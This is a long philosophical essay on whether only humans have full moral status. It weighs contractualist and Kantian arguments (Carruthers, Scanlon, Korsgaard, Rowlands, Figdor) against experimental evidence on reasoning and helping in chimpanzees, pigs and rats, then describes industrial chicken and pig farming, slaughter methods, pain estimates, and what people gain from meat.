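Contractualists think of morality as a set of rules that rational agents would agree on. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wishes or place in society, so nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. T. M. Scanlon's agents know who they are, and look for rules that nobody who wants an agreement could reasonably reject.

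In *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers argues that on either version all humans have moral standing and no animals do. He assumes that most animals can suffer, and that they suffer consciously, as we do. But he thinks they are not rational agents, by which he means beings who can follow general rules and think about what would happen if everyone adopted them. Rational agents make the rules to protect themselves, so the rules would protect a rational Martian but not automatically a pig.

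They would not automatically protect a baby either. Carruthers gives two main reasons why the agents should include all humans. One is social stability. People love their children and ageing parents as deeply as they love anything. If the state could take babies for painful experiments and pay their parents compensation, the parents would resist with violence. He thinks people are rarely so attached to pets, and that pet-keeping may not be universal.

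An earlier book chapter, *Contractualism and Animals* (Carruthers, 1992), gives the other reason. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow adult from a severely disabled one, so a rule that left out some humans would tempt people to leave out more. Excluding animals does not carry this danger, because the line between humans and animals is sharp.

These arguments protect disabled humans in the world as it is, but it is strange that this protection depends on other people's willingness to riot and on the lack of a sharp line between disabled humans and others. Norcross imagines a new birth defect that causes severe intellectual disability, green skin and a complete lack of love between parent and child. He uses it against philosophers who appeal to our sympathy for disabled humans, but it is a problem for Carruthers too. A burn would hurt these children as much as it would hurt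 any other child. But nobody would riot over their treatment, and their green skin would mark a sharp line, so neither argument would give the agents much reason to protect them.

Carruthers insists that such humans are not second-class members of the moral community, because the agents would give them the same basic rights as everyone else. That is a fair description of the rules. But on his theory, burning a disabled man is wrong because of what the man's relatives would do about it or because of the danger to other people, and these seem to be the wrong reasons.

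Carruthers considers what his view implies for animals by imagining Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for ever with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*. She grows bored and uses the painting as a dartboard, and then the cat. Nobody else will ever know, so neither act can upset anyone. Carruthers is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong to the painting, but he admits that throwing darts at the cat is surely wrong and that, according to common sense, it is wrong because of what it does to the cat. He instead explains the wrong indirectly, by saying that the act shows a bad character, but it seems to show this only because the cat suffers.

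### Trustees for those who cannot reason

Contractualists could let someone speak for animals when rational agents make the rules, as a lawyer might represent a pet in a dispute over a will. Scanlon has taken seriously the idea that we can justify our conduct to a trustee who speaks for a being that cannot speak for itself.

Carruthers rejects the idea of trustees for animals, asking why plants, mountains and ancient buildings should not have them as well. But a trustee needs a point of view to represent, and things can go well or badly from a pig's point of view but not from a mountain's.

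Carruthers's other, more serious objection is that nobody would appoint a trustee for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection. The agents cannot use moral beliefs in choosing the rules, because those rules are supposed to determine what is right. But a contractualist must decide who takes part before any agreement exists, and a decision to count only those who can negotiate isn't neutral either. In a paper on Carruthers's book, Norcross argues that all the well-known social contract theories beg the question against animals at this point.

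Regan suggested that the agents should not know which species they will belong to. Carruthers answers that the veil of ignorance hides only features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and that people do not agree about species. But this uses moral beliefs to set up the agreement. If that is allowed, it is hard to see why we cannot also use the belief that Astrid wrongs her cat.

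Carruthers replies that the theory also has to explain where morality comes from and why we care about it. He thinks morality exists because humans needed to live together peacefully, and that including trustees for animals would undermine this explanation. He may be right about the origins of morality, but an institution can come to serve purposes beyond its original one. Courts may have begun as a way to stop feuds between armed men, and they now protect people who could never have fought anyone.

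Bauer and Svolba argue, without appealing to riots or slippery slopes, that agents behind the veil would protect anyone in whom they can recognise themselves. You can imagine being an Egyptian pharaoh worrying about the Nile flooding, but when you try to imagine being a cat, you only picture a rational mind in a cat's body. You can't imagine being a human without reason either, but a car crash could have made you one, whereas no accident could have made you a cat. So your own interests give you a reason to protect humans without reason that doesn't extend to cats.

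This is a more appealing explanation of why all humans should have certain rights, though it still protects a disabled woman because of what could have happened to somebody else. Bauer and Svolba also apply it only to justice, which they regard as just one part of morality. Outside justice, they call the capacity to suffer a "perfectly reasonable criterion" for moral concern, and they think this concern is enough to condemn much of what people do to animals.

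### Setiya's objection to species personism

Setiya, the humanist who thinks being human matters in itself, denies that it matters because humans are a rational species. He thinks species personism confuses admiring a capacity with owing respect to those who have it. We can admire a chess champion's memory without owing her more than we owe anyone else. Similarly, someone can think reason is the most remarkable thing on Earth and still ask why he must therefore consider the interests of those who have it. Setiya argues that species personism would work only if rationality itself included concern for others, so that anyone who reasoned well would have to recognise their claims.

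Kantians can agree that admiration is irrelevant. Korsgaard's remark about the Ming vase shows that Kant did not base our duties on how precious rational beings are. Kantians can also reply that rationality does involve concern for others. Someone who acts for reasons takes her own aims to matter and expects other people to take account of them. The mere fact that the aims are hers gives others no reason to care, so she has to appeal to something about herself that they share, and then she must accept their claims as well.

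This reply has force against anyone who makes demands on others, but less against a man who pursues his own aims and asks nothing of anybody. He can say that his pain gives him a reason to avoid it but gives other people no reason at all. Korsgaard asks why he should then care about the pain he will feel tomorrow. He can answer that he simply does, and it is not clear that he has reasoned badly.

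Even if the Kantian reply succeeds, it gives a defender of eating meat little help. It shows that people who reason must respect one another, but the defender would still have to extend this respect to the woman who has never reasoned without also extending it to pigs. One thing she shares with other people is the capacity to suffer, but pigs have it too, and on Korsgaard's argument our claims against being hurt rest on that shared animal nature.

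### Three burns

Suppose a man presses a hot iron against the arm of a baby, then the arm of a woman who will never be able to reason, and then the side of a pig. All three scream and try to get away. We can grant that the baby and the woman have the faculty and the pig does not.

The obvious reason he wrongs the baby is that he hurts her badly for no good purpose. This explanation doesn't involve her faculty for moral reasoning. She is not weighing reasons, and the burn doesn't interrupt any plans. The woman may make it plain that she wants him to stop, but the pig does this too.

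We can test this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a drug had numbed the baby's arm and the burn would heal without a mark. She would still have the faculty, but the man would no longer wrong her by causing her pain, though he might wrong her in some other way. Now suppose instead that the baby is in pain as before, and doctors discover that the woman never had the faculty, in whatever sense the defender intends. Hardly anyone would conclude that burning her had not wronged her.

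The defender may answer that we judge this way only because she is human. Perhaps so, but then the defender is appealing to her being human, as in something like Williams's view, and no longer to the faculty. Hsiao's argument about the moral community would also exclude the pig, but only by assuming that a code only rational agents can follow protects only them.

A more modest defender could say that the man wrongs all three, but the pig's pain counts for less. DeGrazia and Millum ask what could justify this. We can explain why it is usually worse to kill a human than a cat by pointing to what the human loses. But if the burn hurts the pig and the baby equally, neither has more at stake. They add that if greater mental powers made the same pain count for more, a dog's pain should count for more than a mouse's, and a clever person's pain for more than a slow person's. A defender could avoid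 this by setting a threshold that every human passes, but would still have to explain why pain matters more above it.

The faculty can make a wrong worse when the victim is able to use it. If the man burns an ordinary woman who has told him to stop, he hurts her and also overrides her decision. She may also feel humiliated, because she has what Steinbock calls a desire for self-respect. This may make it worse to burn her than to burn the baby. But it does not make the baby's pain matter less, and we have no more reason to think that it makes the pig's pain matter less.

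### Killing as a separate wrong

Death can take more from one being than from another, so the faculty has a better chance of explaining why it is worse to kill a human. An ordinary adult who dies early loses friendships, unfinished work and years she was looking forward to. DeGrazia and Millum think a healthy cat also loses whatever good her life would have contained, but that she usually loses less and has weaker psychological ties to her future. They conclude that killing a person is usually much worse than killing a cat. They still give the cat's pain the same weight as an equal pain in a person, which is consistent because pain and death are different harms.

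This explanation depends on what the individual will actually lose. A healthy baby loses a future in which she would have reasoned and made plans, though she has no idea of it yet. The woman who will never reason loses the company, music and meals she would have enjoyed, and a pig may lose similar pleasures. The size of the loss therefore doesn't explain why killing her should be far worse than killing the pig. DeGrazia and Millum extend rights to some humans who are not persons, but for other reasons. Anyone who thinks killing this woman is as bad as killing anyone else also needs another reason, perhaps Korsgaard's claim that she is a rational being, Bauer and Svolba's idea of recognition, or the fact that she is human.

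A weaker claim to life also doesn't mean that people may kill an animal for any reason they like. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a house with two children and an invasion of rodents that probably carry disease. If gentler methods have failed, they think the parents may kill the rodents, and may cause some suffering if there is no painless way to do it. The children's health is at stake, and the rodents stand to lose much less by dying than a person would. But DeGrazia and Millum think that an animal with some real awareness of itself over time has rights too, though these are easier to override than a person's. On their view, then, whether killing a pig violates a right depends on how aware pigs are of their own past and future.

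## Whether the faculty is found only in humans

The argument from species normality depends on the claim that no animal has the faculty. Whether that claim is true is a question of fact, as is how aware pigs are of their own past and future. If moral reasoning were part of the normal life of pigs, the argument would give every pig full moral status, even one too badly injured to reason. Hsiao's position also requires animals to lack rational agency completely, since he gives them no moral status.

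Whether the claim is true depends on which power the defender means. The table lists four that are easily confused, with the simpler explanation an experimenter has to rule out for each.

| Power | What would count as evidence | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to evidence | The animal changes its choice when new evidence is stronger than the old, but not when it is weaker | It follows the latest cue |
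| Assessing evidence | It drops a choice on learning that the evidence for it was misleading | It has stopped expecting a reward there |
| Concern for another | It helps an animal in need, even with nothing to gain | It wants company, or wants an unpleasant noise to stop |
| Moral reasoning | It asks whether it should do what it is inclined to do | It acts on a feeling that it never examines |

*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes responding to evidence from assessing it. Suppose you believe there are apples in the cupboard because you saw some. If you look again and find none, you can drop the belief without considering why you held it. But suppose you learn instead that someone had put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee. You have learned nothing new about the cupboard, but you now have a reason to distrust what you saw. To use that reason, you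 have to recognise your earlier glimpse as evidence and judge that it may have misled you. Blakey and colleagues regard this as a basic form of the reflection that Korsgaard thinks only rational beings have, and researchers can test for it without words.

### Chimpanzees weighing evidence

The best evidence comes from *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), a study at a sanctuary in Uganda. The researchers hid food in one of two boxes. In some trials of one experiment, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and chose it, then saw food in the other through a glass pane and could choose again. In other trials, it saw the food first and heard the rattle second. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to stay when it was weaker. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports that they made the rational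 choice two or three times as often as the other.

A second experiment counts against the idea that the chimpanzees simply trust their eyes more than their ears. This time the stronger evidence was a rattle and the weaker was the sight of traces of food behind a box, according to a caption from the paper reproduced in Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025). The chimpanzees again favoured the stronger evidence. Fifteen took part in each of these experiments, according to a conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026).

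The same abstract describes a test of whether 22 chimpanzees could assess evidence. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a picture of an apple glued to a screen. In another, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter took out a stone. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing a clear screen or a leaf, which left the original evidence intact.

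Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence reflectively. A sceptic can reply that a chimpanzee who sees a stone come out of the box may simply stop expecting food there, without considering why it had expected any. But other experiments suggest that apes keep track of how much they know. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees were more willing to swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward if they had not seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues used lenses to make rewards look larger or smaller from different sides. When the two views conflicted, apes looked again before making a final choice. According to a review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds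 did not.

The apes in that research ignored a partner who disagreed with them, whereas the children checked again. Schleihauf, quoted in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, thinks humans are special in that "we give and ask for reasons." A chimpanzee may have a reason to choose a box, but nobody has seen one ask another to justify its choice.

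### Pigs, chickens and cattle

Few people who defend eating meat are thinking of chimpanzees. Pigs can tell individuals and objects apart and use cues from others, as Lori Marino and Christina Colvin described in their 2015 review, *Thinking Pigs*. Blakey and colleagues have since tested whether pigs, dogs and two-year-old children can assess evidence.

Two people took turns indicating which of two screens hid a reward. One was always right, and the other was right only half the time. They first signalled by crouching behind a screen, then by lifting a container, and then by making a sound. An animal or child that had identified the unreliable person should have distrusted that person's new signals from the start, but none of the three groups treated the two people differently. Later, both people signalled at once or stood by while the animals and children begged for a reward. The animals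 and children preferred the reliable person in 49.8% of these trials, about the rate expected by chance.

All three groups followed the signals less as the experiment went on. They may have decided that both people were unreliable, or just become unsure what to do. The test was also hard for pigs, and the researchers excluded 14 of the 35 because they did not reliably follow human signals to begin with. So the result does not show that pigs cannot assess evidence, but it does not support the claim that they can, or that two-year-old children can.

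Most research on chickens has concerned simpler abilities. Marino's 2017 review, *Thinking Chickens*, describes hens that waited longer to get more food, and mother hens whose heart rate rose when a puff of air disturbed their chicks. This suggests some self-control and some sensitivity to the chicks, but a hen could have both without thinking about reasons.

Comstock argues in *Concerning Cattle* that cattle feel pain and want to do things in the near future but are not self-conscious. If so, they lack the sense of a life story on which DeGrazia and Millum base strong rights. Comstock still concludes that people should not eat beef, partly because killing a cow leaves her desires unsatisfied.

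Comstock is also wary of reading too much into how cattle behave. *The Cattle in the Long Cedar Springs Draw* (Comstock, 2018) discusses a scene in a Cormac McCarthy novel where cattle look up at a passing rider and can tell his intentions from the attitude of his horse. To do this, they would have to think about what the rider believed and wanted. A simpler explanation is that they saw a shape, found it unthreatening and went back to eating. Comstock appeals to Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental power if a lower one is enough.

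### Helping and consoling

Pigs do better in experiments on helping. For *Spontaneous helping in pigs is mediated by helper's social attention* (2023), Moscovice, Eggert and colleagues shut 75 young pigs, one at a time, in a compartment beside their group's pen. The other pigs could open the compartment by lifting a handle with the snout, which they had worked out for themselves. In 85% of trials they released the trapped pig within 20 minutes, and they tended to release it sooner if it screamed or tried to escape.

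But the pigs also opened an empty compartment in 68% of trials. Most helpers walked into the compartment after opening it, often when the trapped pig had already left, and their stress hormones stayed low. They may have been curious rather than concerned. They freed some quiet pigs in under a minute, so they were not just trying to stop an unpleasant noise. Moscovice and colleagues conclude that the results partly support the view that the pigs were responding to another's need, but that selfish motives could also explain the results.

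*Do pigs have altruistic behaviour based on cognitive empathy?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pigs had to give up food to spare a littermate an electric shock. One pig in each pair could press a button to get food. Pigs pressed it an average of 23.2 times in an hour if nothing happened to their littermate, but only 4.7 times if the littermate got a shock. When pressing brought no food and shocked only the pig that pressed, the average was 3.7, so a shock to a littermate put pigs off almost as much as a shock to themselves.

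Zhang and colleagues conclude that pigs can connect their own actions with a companion's distress and act to relieve it. They may be right, but the averages come from only six pairs per group, and a littermate's squeal may just be unpleasant to hear. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group in which pressing the button produced an equally unpleasant noise without hurting another pig.

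Pigs may console each other too. For *Domestic pigs (Sus scrofa) engage in non-random post-conflict affiliation with third parties* (2022), Cordoni, Comin and colleagues filmed 216 conflicts among 104 pigs in Italian woodland. After a fight, uninvolved pigs often approached the victim and touched it with their snouts, and the victim then showed fewer signs of anxiety, such as yawning and scratching. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a study of marmosets, points out that bystanders may do this to calm themselves, because fights upset them too. The pigs that offered contact showed no drop in anxiety, which counts against that explanation, but this comparison covered only ten of them.

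Experiments on rats have gone further in ruling out a wish for company as the motive for helping. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, used a divider to keep a free rat apart from one trapped in a restrainer, even after the door opened. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty restrainer learned to open it. A review, *In search of prosociality in rodents*, found five other studies in which rodents learned to free a companion without getting any contact afterwards. A rat might still free another to end its own discomfort, but people sometimes help for that reason too.

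Some reports of animal kindness are much weaker evidence. In a 2025 study, mice licked unconscious cagemates and pulled on their tongues, as if to revive them. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, notes that the unconscious mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the sleeping mice used for comparison lay on their bellies. The unusual position and open mouth may have been enough to prompt grooming. Arakawa adds that if we call this behavior rescue, we would also have to consider calling mice murderous when they eat each other.

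### Moral feelings without moral responsibility

Even if a pig or a rat helps another because it cares, Hsiao would say that this is not moral behaviour, because the animal has not reflected critically on what to do. On his view, the animal is doing what it happens to feel like doing.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands disagrees in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), where he argues that an animal can act for moral reasons without being responsible for what it does. If an animal helps another out of compassion for its suffering, that suffering is the animal's reason for helping, and it is a moral reason whether or not the animal can think about it. He thinks we should not praise or blame the animal, because it cannot examine its motives. Rowlands calls such a being a moral subject.

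People often act in the same way. A man who sees a child fall into a river may jump in before thinking. Hsiao could reply that the man, unlike the animal, can reflect and so controls what he does. Rowlands doubts that reflection provides this control, because if our feelings can make us act without control, our thoughts about those feelings can too.

Rowlands has the better account of motives. The man jumps in because the child is drowning, and that would still be his reason even if he had lost the ability to reflect on it. But Hsiao is right that responsibility takes more than a kind impulse. When a toddler fails to share, we don't blame the toddler the way we would blame an adult, and one difference is that the adult can consider whether she is being fair.

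If Rowlands is right, a defender of eating meat cannot say that only humans act for moral reasons, but can still say that only humans reason about morality. Even the weaker claim, that pigs act for moral reasons, remains uncertain, since none of the experiments on pigs clearly shows that the helper acts because the other pig is suffering.

### Figdor on human uniqueness

In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor criticises the view that human mental abilities give all humans a higher status than any animal. She thinks it is a mistake to look for a mental power that raises humans above animals. Psychologists once treated the human mind as the standard and asked how close animals came to it. Many now treat humans as one evolved species among others, and some retest people under the conditions they use for animals.

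From this point of view, a difference between human and animal reasoning is like any other difference between evolved traits. Eagles see better than we do and dogs have a better sense of smell, but nobody thinks this gives them a higher moral status, so being better at reasoning should not raise the status of a whole species either. Figdor argues that differences between evolved capacities cannot by themselves make some lives more valuable, and that people who think they can do so because they already value human lives more. This makes their argument circular, and Figdor calls the result "psychological speciesism".

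This is a fair criticism of people who keep revising the test. Someone who says that only humans reason may, after hearing about the chimpanzees, reply that only humans reason in a *sophisticated* way. Unless he can explain why that extra sophistication matters, he seems to be choosing the standard because humans meet it.

But Figdor's principle is too strong. The capacity to feel pain also evolved, and most people think it makes a moral difference between a pig and a cabbage. An evolved capacity can matter if there is an independent reason why it should. Moral reasoning, for example, matters to responsibility because it would be unfair to blame someone who could not have understood that she was doing wrong. Given Figdor's argument, then, a defender can still claim that humans are unique, but cannot treat uniqueness itself as a reason for higher status.

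### Drawing a line through a matter of degree

Moral reasoning in the demanding sense still looks exclusively human, as does justifying oneself to others in language. None of these experiments shows an animal asking whether it should do what it wants, or whether a rule would be fair to everyone. Responding to evidence is certainly not exclusive to humans, and assessing it probably isn't either. A defender who wants a faculty that no animal has should therefore choose moral reasoning rather than rational agency in general.

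Blakey and colleagues note that if rationality requires being able to say why one believes something, it begins between the ages of about five and seven. A defender who sets the standard this high needs species normality or root capacities to cover every younger child as well as people with profound disabilities. With a lower standard, the same reasoning starts to protect animals. If assessing evidence is enough, and chimpanzees normally do it, then every chimpanzee has the faculty, including newborns and those with brain damage.

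The demanding power may also develop gradually out of the simpler ones. Someone whose colleague repeatedly breaks promises first learns not to expect the colleague at one meeting, then at another, and eventually concludes that the colleague is unreliable. Blakey and colleagues suggest that reflection could grow out of unreflective responses in this way. If it did, humans and other animals would differ in degree, and the defender would face the familiar difficulty of explaining why a small step across a threshold should matter so much.

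He might answer that gradual changes can have abrupt results, as when slowly heated water boils, and perhaps language changes thinking that much. But he would still have to explain why the change affects how others may treat the individual. A girl who has just learned to explain why hitting is wrong can do something that no pig can do, and her parents can now hold her to that rule, but hitting her was just as wrong the week before.

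## What industrial meat production does to animals and gives to people

Even if only humans reason about morality, a defender of eating meat still has to show what that difference allows people to do. The answer depends partly on how farms treat animals and what people get in return.

### How many animals, and how many on industrial farms

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* gives rates for 2022 that come to roughly 76 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cows a year. Ducks come second, at 4.2 billion in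 2024, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The FAO records fish by weight, so nobody knows how many fish are killed.

Estimates of how many animals live on industrial farms are less certain. For the United States, *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024) combines the national farm census with the government's definition of a concentrated feeding operation, which is roughly a farm that confines a large number of animals for at least 45 days a year. By this measure, 98.6% of pigs, 74.9% of cows and over 99.9% of meat chickens live on factory farms. But the definition doesn't consider how much space the animals have (Our World in Data, *How many animals are factory-farmed?*, 2023).

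Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimated in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* that 74% of the world's farmed land animals alive at any given time are on industrial farms, but they warned that this figure relies heavily on an outside source whose methods are unclear. The industrial share of animals slaughtered in a year is probably higher, because chickens are the animals most likely to live on industrial farms and a barn can raise several flocks a year. If 90% of chickens come from such farms, as Our World in Data assumes for illustration, that is more than 60 billion birds a year.

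### The life of a meat chicken

The most thorough official review is *Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Broilers are chickens raised for meat. EU farmers raise about 6 billion a year, mostly indoors and at high densities, and send them to slaughter at 28 to 42 days old.

Breeding has made meat chickens grow very fast. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* describes an experiment that compared breeds from different periods. At 56 days, a typical 1957 bird weighed just under a kilogram, a 1978 bird 1.8 kg and a 2005 bird 4.2 kg. A modern bird's muscles grow faster than its bones, which strains its legs.

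Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed how well 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, although farmers had already culled some lame birds. These figures are old, and breeders have since paid more attention to legs. Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, cite evidence that leg health improved over 25 years of selection in commercial breeding lines. They also warn against blaming fast growth alone, since diet, infection and lack of exercise contribute. Heavy birds move less, which weakens their legs and reduces their movement further.

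Regulators measure crowding in kilograms of bird per square metre. The Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* gives the national legal limit as 33 kg, rising to 39 or 42 kg for farms that meet extra conditions. At 42 kg, a bird weighing 2.5 kg has slightly less floor than a sheet of A4 paper. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that above 11 kg, or about four such birds per square metre, crowding starts to damage the birds' feet and restrict walking and other behaviour they need. They were 66–100% certain of this conclusion.

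Crowding is an incomplete measure of welfare, though. *Comparison of Chinese Broiler Production Systems in Economic Performance and Animal Welfare* reports that ordinary cage farms kept birds at twice the density of floor farms, but lost 3.8% of them before slaughter, while floor farms lost 6.9%. Survival is an incomplete measure too, because a bird can survive in a cage without being able to do much there.

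Broilers' parents carry the same genes for fast growth but must live long enough to breed, and if they ate freely they would become obese and less fertile. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, sometimes feeding them only every other day. According to Nielsen and colleagues, farmers across the EU also commonly trim the beaks of chicks meant for breeding and remove parts of their toes or combs, to limit how much the birds later injure each other. The EFSA opinion recommends ending these mutilations, feed restriction, and the use of cages for breeding birds.

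### The life of a pig

A pig raised for meat usually lives about six months. In its first days, a farm worker may cut off its tail and, if it is male, castrate it. Our World in Data notes that farmers commonly do both without anaesthetic. They dock tails because bored or stressed pigs bite each other's tails, and castrate males because meat from some uncastrated boars smells unpleasant when cooked. EU law forbids routine tail docking, but most pigs in the EU still have docked tails.

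After weaning, pigs typically live in groups in indoor pens with hard, slatted floors and little to root in. The EU requires at least 0.65 square metres for a pig weighing 100 kg, which is enough to lie down but not to keep a separate place for dung, as pigs do when they have room. Respiratory disease and stomach ulcers are common.

Breeding sows live longer than pigs raised for meat, often in closer confinement. For the first four weeks after insemination, EU law allows farmers to keep a sow in a stall too narrow to turn around in. It also allows a similar crate from a week before she gives birth until her piglets are weaned. The crate makes her less likely to crush the piglets when she lies down, but prevents her from building a nest, which sows try to do even without straw. Some European countries have stricter rules. The United States has no federal limit on how long a sow may spend in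 a stall, though several states restrict the use of stalls.

### Transport and slaughter

The EU's 2005 transport regulation allows chickens to be transported for up to 12 hours without food or water, not counting loading and unloading, and pigs for up to 24 hours if they have water throughout. Many journeys are much shorter.

At many slaughterhouses, workers hang live chickens upside down by their legs on a moving line. The line draws their heads through electrified water to stun them, a machine cuts their necks, and the carcasses go into a tank of scalding water. If a bird's wing touches the water before its head does, the bird gets a painful shock and may still be alive when the blade reaches it, according to material from the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards that campaigners ask food companies to adopt. Gas stunning avoids hanging conscious birds on the line.

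Large slaughterhouses often stun pigs by lowering them in groups into carbon dioxide. The gas does not make them unconscious immediately, and in 2020 EFSA's experts called high concentrations a serious welfare concern because they cause pain, fear and breathing difficulty. Electrical stunning works faster when staff place the electrodes correctly, but they have to handle and restrain each pig. Stunning failure rates therefore vary across the industry, depending on the method and how well each slaughterhouse uses it.

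### Evidence that these animals feel pain

Few people on either side of this debate doubt that chickens and pigs feel pain, and Hsiao calls the scientific evidence overwhelming. Both species have nerves that detect injury and brains that process the signals. They guard injured limbs, and painkillers make them behave more normally.

Some of the best evidence that animals feel pain comes from letting them choose. A white paper for the Better Chicken Commitment describes research finding that even moderately lame broilers were in pain and that chickens could medicate themselves by eating feed containing a painkiller. In a well-known experiment, lame broilers ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and the lamest ate the most. A reflex would explain why a bird pulls its foot away from something sharp, but not why it would choose feed that relieves a sore leg.

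### Counting hours in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how much pain a typical farmed animal experiences. Its researchers count any unpleasant feeling as pain, including hunger and frustration, and sort it into four levels. The table leaves out "annoying" pain, which is easy to ignore most of the time, and gives the other three. It uses figures from the institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* to compare a fast-growing broiler that reaches 2.5 kg in 42 days with a slower-growing one that takes 56 days and is kept to better standards. The lifetime totals follow from the institute's estimates of how much pain switching to the second would prevent and what percentage of the total that is.

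| Level of pain | What it does to the animal | Fast-growing broiler, lifetime total | Amount prevented by slower growth and better standards (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | Stays in its attention and makes ordinary activities harder | About 330 hours | 79 hours (−99 to 260) |
| Disabling | Prevents nearly all enjoyment and most activity | About 50 hours | 33 hours (13 to 53) |
| Excruciating | Is unbearable even for a few seconds | About 32 seconds | 25 seconds (5 to 45) |

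If a broiler is awake for about 17 hours a day, the hurtful and disabling pain together would take up roughly half its waking life. Lameness is the most serious problem for the average bird. A broiler's mother may suffer much more, with at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain from hunger.

To produce such figures, researchers divide each problem into stages and estimate how long each stage lasts, what share of that time the animal spends at each level of pain, and what proportion of animals it affects. They multiply these numbers. If a leg disorder lasts 100 hours, causes disabling pain for a fifth of that time and affects one bird in four, it adds five hours of disabling pain to the average bird's total. The researchers also give a range for each estimate and combine the ranges by running many simulations.

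Severity is the hardest part to judge, because nobody can observe pain directly. Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes a test in which three animal welfare scientists repeated four of the institute's estimates for chickens, using the same references. Their ranges often overlapped by less than half, which suggests that people using the method are too confident in their numbers. But the institute usually estimated less total time in pain than the other scientists did, and it used the "excruciating" category more sparingly, so it is unlikely to be simply exaggerating.

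The test could not rule out a bias towards reform. The institute estimated much less pain from heat stress in slower-growing birds than the other scientists did, and a low estimate makes the breeds the institute recommends look better. Three scientists and four estimates are also too few to establish how reliable the method is.

The institute's totals may be too low because they leave out infections and skin sores. They may be too high because they add up pains that may occur at the same time, and a bird with two pains at once may not suffer twice as much. The institute also has little evidence about how strongly broilers want to forage, perch or bathe in dust. The method provides no estimate of how many hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. The totals are therefore best read as rough estimates. The prediction that slower growth would reduce disabling pain is firmer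 than the prediction about hurtful pain, whose range includes an increase.

In a separate analysis, the Welfare Footprint Institute used the method to compare ways of slaughtering broilers. It estimated that the average bird suffers about one second of excruciating pain if an electrical waterbath stuns effectively, but 70 seconds if the slaughterhouse uses settings chosen to reduce damage to the carcass.

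### What people get from meat

According to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), the world produced 374 million tonnes of meat in 2024, or about 46 kg per person. Meat is a concentrated source of protein, iron, zinc and vitamin B12. Most people who can afford it enjoy it, and for many it is part of family recipes, religious festivals and hospitality. People who give up meat may lose some of these customs as well as a taste they enjoy.

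Most adults in rich countries can be healthy without meat. In 2025 the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the main professional body for American dietitians, said that well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets can meet adults' nutritional needs. Vegans need vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified foods. The academy's statement does not cover children or people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, whereas its 2016 statement endorsed these diets at every stage of life. The German Nutrition Society said in 2024 there was too little evidence to recommend for or against vegan diets for these groups.

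Such diets are harder for people who are allergic to soya, nuts or pulses, for those with some digestive diseases, and for anyone who cannot get supplements or a varied diet. Food Ingredients First's *UN FAO* reports that access to animal foods remains uneven and that gains per person are limited in poorer regions. In these regions, a small amount of meat or egg may matter a great deal to a child who eats mostly one staple crop. But the people who most need animal foods often get them from a few hens or goats rather than from industrial farms, so their need is not necessarily a reason for industrial farming.

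Price is a more direct reason, since industrial farms produce meat cheaply. 3tres3's *Global meat production set to rise in 2024* (2024) reproduces an FAO forecast that attributes strong demand for poultry to its affordability. Restaurant and catering companies that promised to switch to slower-growing breeds have struggled to do so, and many blame the cost, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence*. A small rise in the price of chicken might lead a poor household to buy less, even if a wealthy one would hardly notice. The industry also provides work for farmers, slaughterhouse workers, feed growers and drivers, some of them in places with few other jobs.

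### The producers' case

European farming organisations attacked the EFSA opinion on the day it came out. Their joint statement, *EFSA Scientific Opinion on broilers on farms* (2023), predicted that the recommendations would lead to the loss of most of Europe's poultry sector. FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023) quotes their calculation that the density limit would cut the number of birds in each barn by 72%. Farmers would also have to invest heavily while still repaying earlier loans.

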